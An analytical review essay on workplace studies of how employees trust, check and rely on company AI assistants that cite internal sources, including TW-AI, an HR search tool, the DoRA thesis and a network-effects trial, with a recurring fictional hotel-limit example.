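Some of the junior designers worried about hallucinations but found checking a chore. Others found the answers persuasive and trusted them highly, in some cases without knowing that a model could make things up. A company assistant will also have users like these, and new staff are the least likely to notice that a rule is out of date.

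TW-AI has a web check and a comparison with other AI models, in addition to "Source", which matches answers with company data. The web check highlights a statement in blue if it finds similar content and in red if it doesn't. A separate mode ranks the answers by the weighted number of checks they passed.

Such a ranking would help little with the Berlin question, because both limits match a company file and neither the web nor other models can show which one is in force. Checking the web and comparing models' answers suit public questions better, although models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

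### A trust score that rose from −0.1 to 3.65

Yoon and colleagues then recruited 20 practitioners to try the prototype. Each began with at least two of five existing tools, including ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They asked for the most serious problem in Netflix's interface, looked for evidence and chose one problem to work on. Then they did the same with TW-AI.

After each round, participants rated five statements about whether the tool would make them more efficient, whether they understood when to use it, whether they had control, and whether they had confidence and trust in its results. A good rating counted as 1, an okay rating as 0 and "needs improvement" as −1, so the total could range from −5 to +5. The mean total was −0.1 for the existing tools and 3.65 for TW-AI.

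Twenty people each rated five statements, giving 100 ratings. A mean of 3.65 implies that good ratings outnumbered bad ones by 73, so at least 73 were good. The existing tools received almost equal numbers of good and bad ratings.

The rise of 3.75 points is 37.5% of the scale's range, a far larger share than in the experiments that tested sources alone. But the TW-AI score measures more than trust. Only two of the five statements concern belief in the results, though ratings for those two improved the most. A tool could score 3 out of 5 by being quick, clear and easy to control.

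Yoon and colleagues write that 20 participants were too few to establish statistical significance, and they report no test. Chance is still an unlikely explanation for such a large rise, unless people's scores varied almost as widely as the scale allows. The study's design is a bigger problem than its small sample.

Everyone used the existing tools first and worked on Netflix both times, so by the second round they had already researched the question and had an answer in mind. One participant said her confidence grew because TW-AI did the checking she used to do by hand and its results closely matched her own judgement. The first round also took more work because participants had to switch between tools and find their own evidence. People may also be polite about a prototype when its designers ask for their opinion.

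The study also didn't compare answers with sources to answers without them. Two of the five existing tools, Bing AI and Wrtn, already linked to web pages, and Bard had its own web check. TW-AI added the company-data match, the other two checks and the ranking together, so we can't tell from the score how much each contributed. A fairer test would have half the participants start with TW-AI and give different groups one function each.

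### What they said about company data

In the interviews, participants particularly valued the "Source" function. Five of them said that answers based on and checked against internal company data were more objective and trustworthy than data from people. This overstates the difference, since people also run the usability tests and write up the results.

The paper states that participants rated "Source" the highest of the three functions, but it doesn't give a separate rating for each one. The study did not measure accuracy, so this result can't support earlier findings that retrieval-augmented generation makes AI more accurate, although the paper presents it as support. It is partly a matter of opinion which problem in Netflix's interface is the most serious, and nobody compared participants' choices with other evidence, such as complaints from Netflix's users.

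Yoon and colleagues also don't report which data "Source" searched during the test, or whether it found the matches live or displayed ones prepared in advance. The participants worked on Netflix, and there is no sign that they had Netflix's internal research. One participant felt that, because TW-AI was a prototype, they were following the functions provided more than they were in control. Participants who praised the use of company data may therefore have been praising the idea of such a function more than matches they had inspected.

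Part of the trust came from the offer of checks, and would be the same if the checks worked badly. One participant felt that the existing tools "don't care whether the information is true or false", while TW-AI seemed to allow for error. Another trusted it more because its verification functions suggested that someone had thought about reliability.

Others were more careful. One rated their trust in ordinary AI at 30% and in TW-AI at 70%, and would still do research to cover the rest. Another, who had not yet acted on any of the results, said "I wonder if it's really correct" and expected their trust to grow with use.

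Six participants liked having evidence to show colleagues. This use of sources hardly appears in the laboratory studies, where each person judges an answer alone. In a firm, an employee can use a link to persuade a manager who never saw the question, and if neither of them opens it, both may accept a wrong answer.

### A human-resources assistant in daily use

Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied an assistant at a technology company with more than 300,000 staff. Employees already used it for questions about leave, pay and travel. The company had introduced a search tool that can answer from its human-resources documents and link to the sources, but kept the older search system running. The researchers analysed search logs, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten, six of whom worked on introducing the new tool.

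Survey respondents rated the new tool more helpful than the old one (3.76 against 3.12 out of 5). They also trusted it more, but the difference was smaller (3.92 against 3.72). The survey's introduction may have influenced the trust ratings, because it described the new tool as giving source-backed answers from content that people had reviewed.

Thirteen of the 25 employees said they never or rarely clicked the sources in AI answers, and 12 said they sometimes or often did. According to Ali and colleagues, some employees skipped the sources because the answer was all they needed. Others checked the answer by judging whether it sounded plausible, rewording the question, comparing the answer with the old system or asking a colleague. A firm that counted only clicks would miss most of these checks. But plausibility is a weak check on a hotel spending limit, since 180 euros sounds as reasonable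 as 150.

The logs cover 1,226 searches with the new tool in six countries over two weeks in the summer of 2025. Employees clicked on a result in about 58% of these searches, and did so more often when an AI answer appeared than when it didn't. In Pew's data on Google searches, by contrast, people clicked less often when an AI summary appeared.

The difference within the company may have little to do with the AI answers. About 296 of the 343 searches that produced an AI answer were in the Netherlands, where employees clicked the most overall. The Dutch searches were often about policies and procedures, which may require more reading than a request for a salary certificate. The logs also count clicks on any search result, so they don't show how often people opened a source to check an answer.

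People seem to check more when more is at stake. One interviewee, who was responsible for the company's AI and knowledge tools, said "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", and described consulting managers, colleagues and family before a big decision. Interviewees used the AI's summaries for quick orientation on general questions, but preferred source documents or a person for complex or risky ones. This is sensible if people can tell which questions are risky, but an employee who books three nights at the old rate probably doesn't think of it as a risky decision.

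### Leaving after a wrong answer

Ali and colleagues also report that employees quickly stopped using the assistant when its answers were wrong or irrelevant, and that they could use the old system instead. They don't say how many people stopped or for how long, and the logs don't track individual users.

The survey provides little evidence about whether users give up after a poor answer. Of the 25 respondents, 19 said they would reword the question. Ali and colleagues suggest that some of the other six gave up. But respondents could also choose to contact human resources, ask a colleague, or say that the answers were always good, so those six may have chosen one of these reasonable options.

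The trust ratings come mostly from regular users, as 19 of the 25 respondents used the new tool at least weekly. Employees who had abandoned it after a wrong answer were less likely to appear in the survey, as were factory workers without a laptop. Interviewees said these workers relied on managers and local staff instead. Average trust across the company could therefore be lower than 3.92, and average trust among users could rise simply because people who distrusted the tool had stopped using it.

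Interviewees and survey respondents complained of outdated articles, missing tags and information scattered over several pages, and employees sometimes blamed the AI for these faults in the documents. Switching to another tool may not help them. For example, an employee who stops using the assistant because it gave an outdated 2024 hotel limit may find the same policy in the old search system, because the file itself has not been corrected.

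### Trust borrowed from the employer

An employee may believe an answer because the tool belongs to the company. One interviewee, who worked on pay and human-resources tools, said that people "innately trust things internally" and were trusting AI too much. Ali and colleagues conclude that employees sometimes accepted answers without looking at the source because the answers came through an approved platform.

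This would help explain why so many people leave a link unopened, but the evidence is thin. The interviewee was describing colleagues, and the study did not test whether the company's name made anyone more trusting. The survey result is consistent with the idea. The old system, which had no generative AI, received almost the same trust rating as the new one. This may be because both carried the employer's authority, or because both gave access to human-resources documents that employees had found reliable.

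Trusting an internal tool is partly reasonable because the employer, unlike the provider of an outside chatbot, has the current policies, chose the supplier and will have to deal with the consequences of widespread errors. But the company's approval of the tool does not mean that anyone has approved the sentence that gives the hotel limit. Users can also give the source too much authority, since the 2024 policy is a real company document with the company's logo on it.

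Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review what is known about tools that answer questions on an organisation's behalf, such as customer-service chatbots and employers' knowledge assistants. They separate reliance from two earlier steps that studies often conflate with it. The first is scepticism, which is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and the second is verification, which is checking it. Someone can be sceptical and still not check, or check and miss the error.

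Of the 18 studies in their table, nearly all measured reliance, but only six looked at verification and two at scepticism. Most did not involve a real organisation's own tool. Blanchard and colleagues write that a branded interface may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust an answer, but that researchers have hardly studied this. A simple experiment could test this by showing employees the same answers and links, half of them under the company's name and half under an unknown supplier's.

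An employer that puts its name on an assistant doesn't always take responsibility for the answers. The interviewee with the house said that the company told its users, "You can use AI, but the risk is on you", and wondered how to get people to use the tool on those terms. This is awkward for employees, because the company presents the assistant as the place to find its rules but leaves them to face the consequences if it gets a rule wrong.

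Courts may not always accept that arrangement. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The case concerned a customer, so it doesn't settle what an employer owes an employee who overspends on a hotel.

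### General warnings, specific warnings and approved sources

Many organisations attach a general warning to their assistants. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not significantly affect whether medical students took its diagnostic advice.

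Specific information looks more promising, though few studies have tested it. Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, and they became better at catching its errors in three kinds of task. At the fictional firm, a note that the hotel limits changed in January 2026 would probably help employees more than a reminder that AI can be wrong, because they would know what to look for. The firm could show the note only beside answers about hotels, so people would have less reason to ignore it.

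It is less clear whether people are naturally more careful with some subjects than with others. The interviews at the technology company suggest they are, but Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one in the same experiment.

Employees also care about who stands behind a source. Tas and Bittner (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy GenAI*, interviewed 21 people at a large German bank that was piloting an assistant, and combined the interviews with a review of earlier research. They identified nine recurring issues with citations and twelve things users needed, and turned these into sixteen design principles in four groups:

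- whether the content is accurate and can be verified;
- whether the source is credible and the institution endorses it;
- whether the system is transparent and explains itself;
- whether the citations suit the individual user and the way that person thinks.

The second group goes beyond the support tests that researchers run on citations. A draft memo and an approved policy can contain the same sentence about hotel limits, and a citation to either will pass a support test, but only the policy binds the firm. Displaying a document's owner, date and approval status beside the link would be an obvious way to show endorsement. In the human-resources study, Ali and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that every article have an owner who is told about the poor answers it produces.

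Experts who evaluated the bank principles found them useful, though more so in some contexts than others. Their judgement doesn't show that employees would make better decisions with citations designed this way. An approval mark could also mislead employees if nobody removes it from the 2024 policy.

### Less editing after four weeks

*Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs* (Sobha, 2024) is one of the few studies that followed the same employees over time. It took place at the Dutch Ministry of Finance and used a purpose-built assistant called DoRA, which ran on GPT-3.5, now an old model. Of the 13 participants, four wrote texts on their own, five wrote them with DoRA, and four rated the results. Each text either summarised one document or compared two, on subjects such as auditing and the state budget.

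The five people with DoRA could chat with it for as long as they liked. They then picked its best response, edited it and handed it in. Four weeks later they repeated the task with the same documents. Sobha measured reliance by how closely the final text resembled DoRA's version.

The edits amounted to about 6% of the characters in DoRA's text in the first session and about 1% in the second. A measure of overlapping word sequences, on which 1 means identical, rose from 0.91 to 1.0 after rounding. Both changes were statistically significant, but they are based on six pairs of texts, two of them from the same person.

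Sobha concludes that reliance grew with experience and was heading towards overreliance. Other explanations are at least as plausible:

- In the first session, a fault let people start chatting before DoRA had finished processing their documents. Sobha fixed it before the second session, so DoRA's texts may have needed less editing.
- The participants had done the same task before and may have known better what to ask for. They exchanged slightly more messages the second time, 16 compared with 13, so they may have corrected the text through the chat instead of by hand.
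- They may have been bored. The average session fell from 40 minutes to 13, although this change was not statistically significant.

Less editing is a problem only if the text still needed editing. The raters compared texts from the second session with texts that other experts had written alone, scoring each from 1 to 7. The table shows the average scores for five pairs of texts.

| Quality | Experts alone | Experts with DoRA |
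|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Accuracy | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Structure | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Grammar and spelling | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Overall satisfaction | 6.0 | 4.6 |

Sobha writes in the thesis's abstract that the assisted texts did not match the quality of the experts' own. But with only five pairs, none of the differences is statistically significant, and Sobha elsewhere calls the result inconclusive. For one of the five tasks, the assisted text scored higher on every measure except spelling and grammar, where the two were equal.

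Still, the pattern is worrying. The assisted texts were tidier but less complete, and the people who handed them in had changed almost nothing. Missing content is hard to notice in a well-structured summary because the reader has to know the original. DoRA's design may have contributed to the omissions. It gave the model ten passages of about 380 words each, so anything outside those passages could not appear in the summary.

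The participants noticed the faults. One said that DoRA's summary was mostly right but contained falsehoods, and that the details caused distrust. The same person thought such systems were better on efficiency but not yet on quality. As in the PaperTrail study, people kept most of the tool's text despite their doubts.

Sobha urges caution because the sample was small, and notes that most of the volunteers were comfortable with technology or curious about the tool. A study could test whether reliance grows over time by planting known errors in the assistant's texts each month and counting how many remain after editing.

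### More projects and more contacts

The largest workplace trial, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026), studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. The researchers randomly chose who would receive an assistant that could search the firm's own records. After three months, they measured its effects on knowledge and collaboration networks, a different outcome from those discussed so far. Random assignment makes this far stronger evidence of cause and effect than the before-and-after comparisons at the ministry or with TW-AI.

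The results were substantial, according to HCL Review's *Organizational Network Transformation Through Grounded GenAI*, a summary of the trial:

| Average increase over three months | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues the employee worked with | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Colleagues the employee shared knowledge with | 5.2 | 0.8 |

Employees with the assistant also took on more projects and were more satisfied with their access to knowledge. Customer-facing sales staff took on about 3.6 more projects, while technical specialists saw a smaller increase. The specialists also became more sought after as sources of knowledge.

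None of these measures shows whether people trusted the right answers. Checking takes time, so an employee who accepts every answer unread may finish more projects than one who opens each source. The consequences of a wrong answer may appear months later, in a customer's complaint or an audit, and may affect another team. Satisfaction has the same weakness, because someone who quickly gets the wrong hotel limit is satisfied until their expense claim is rejected. Continued use, such as the 90% of users who stayed with Bloomberg's assistant, has it too.

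High productivity could equally reflect good judgement by employees. If the assistant was nearly always right, accepting most answers quickly was the best thing to do. Checking this would require a record of which answers were wrong and what employees did with them.

The reason for the extra contacts is also unclear. An earlier version of the paper, *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, proposed that the assistant helped people with different expertise understand each other. The revised version proposes that it freed up time for working together. Both versions add that the assistant made people more valuable to their colleagues as sources of knowledge.

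More contact could improve checking if employees used it to ask a specialist whether an answer was right, as some did at the company with the human-resources assistant. It could also spread errors. Suppose an employee without the assistant asks a colleague who has it for the Berlin limit and is told "180 euros". The employee hears the figure from someone they trust but doesn't see the link to the 2024 policy, whose date might have revealed the error.
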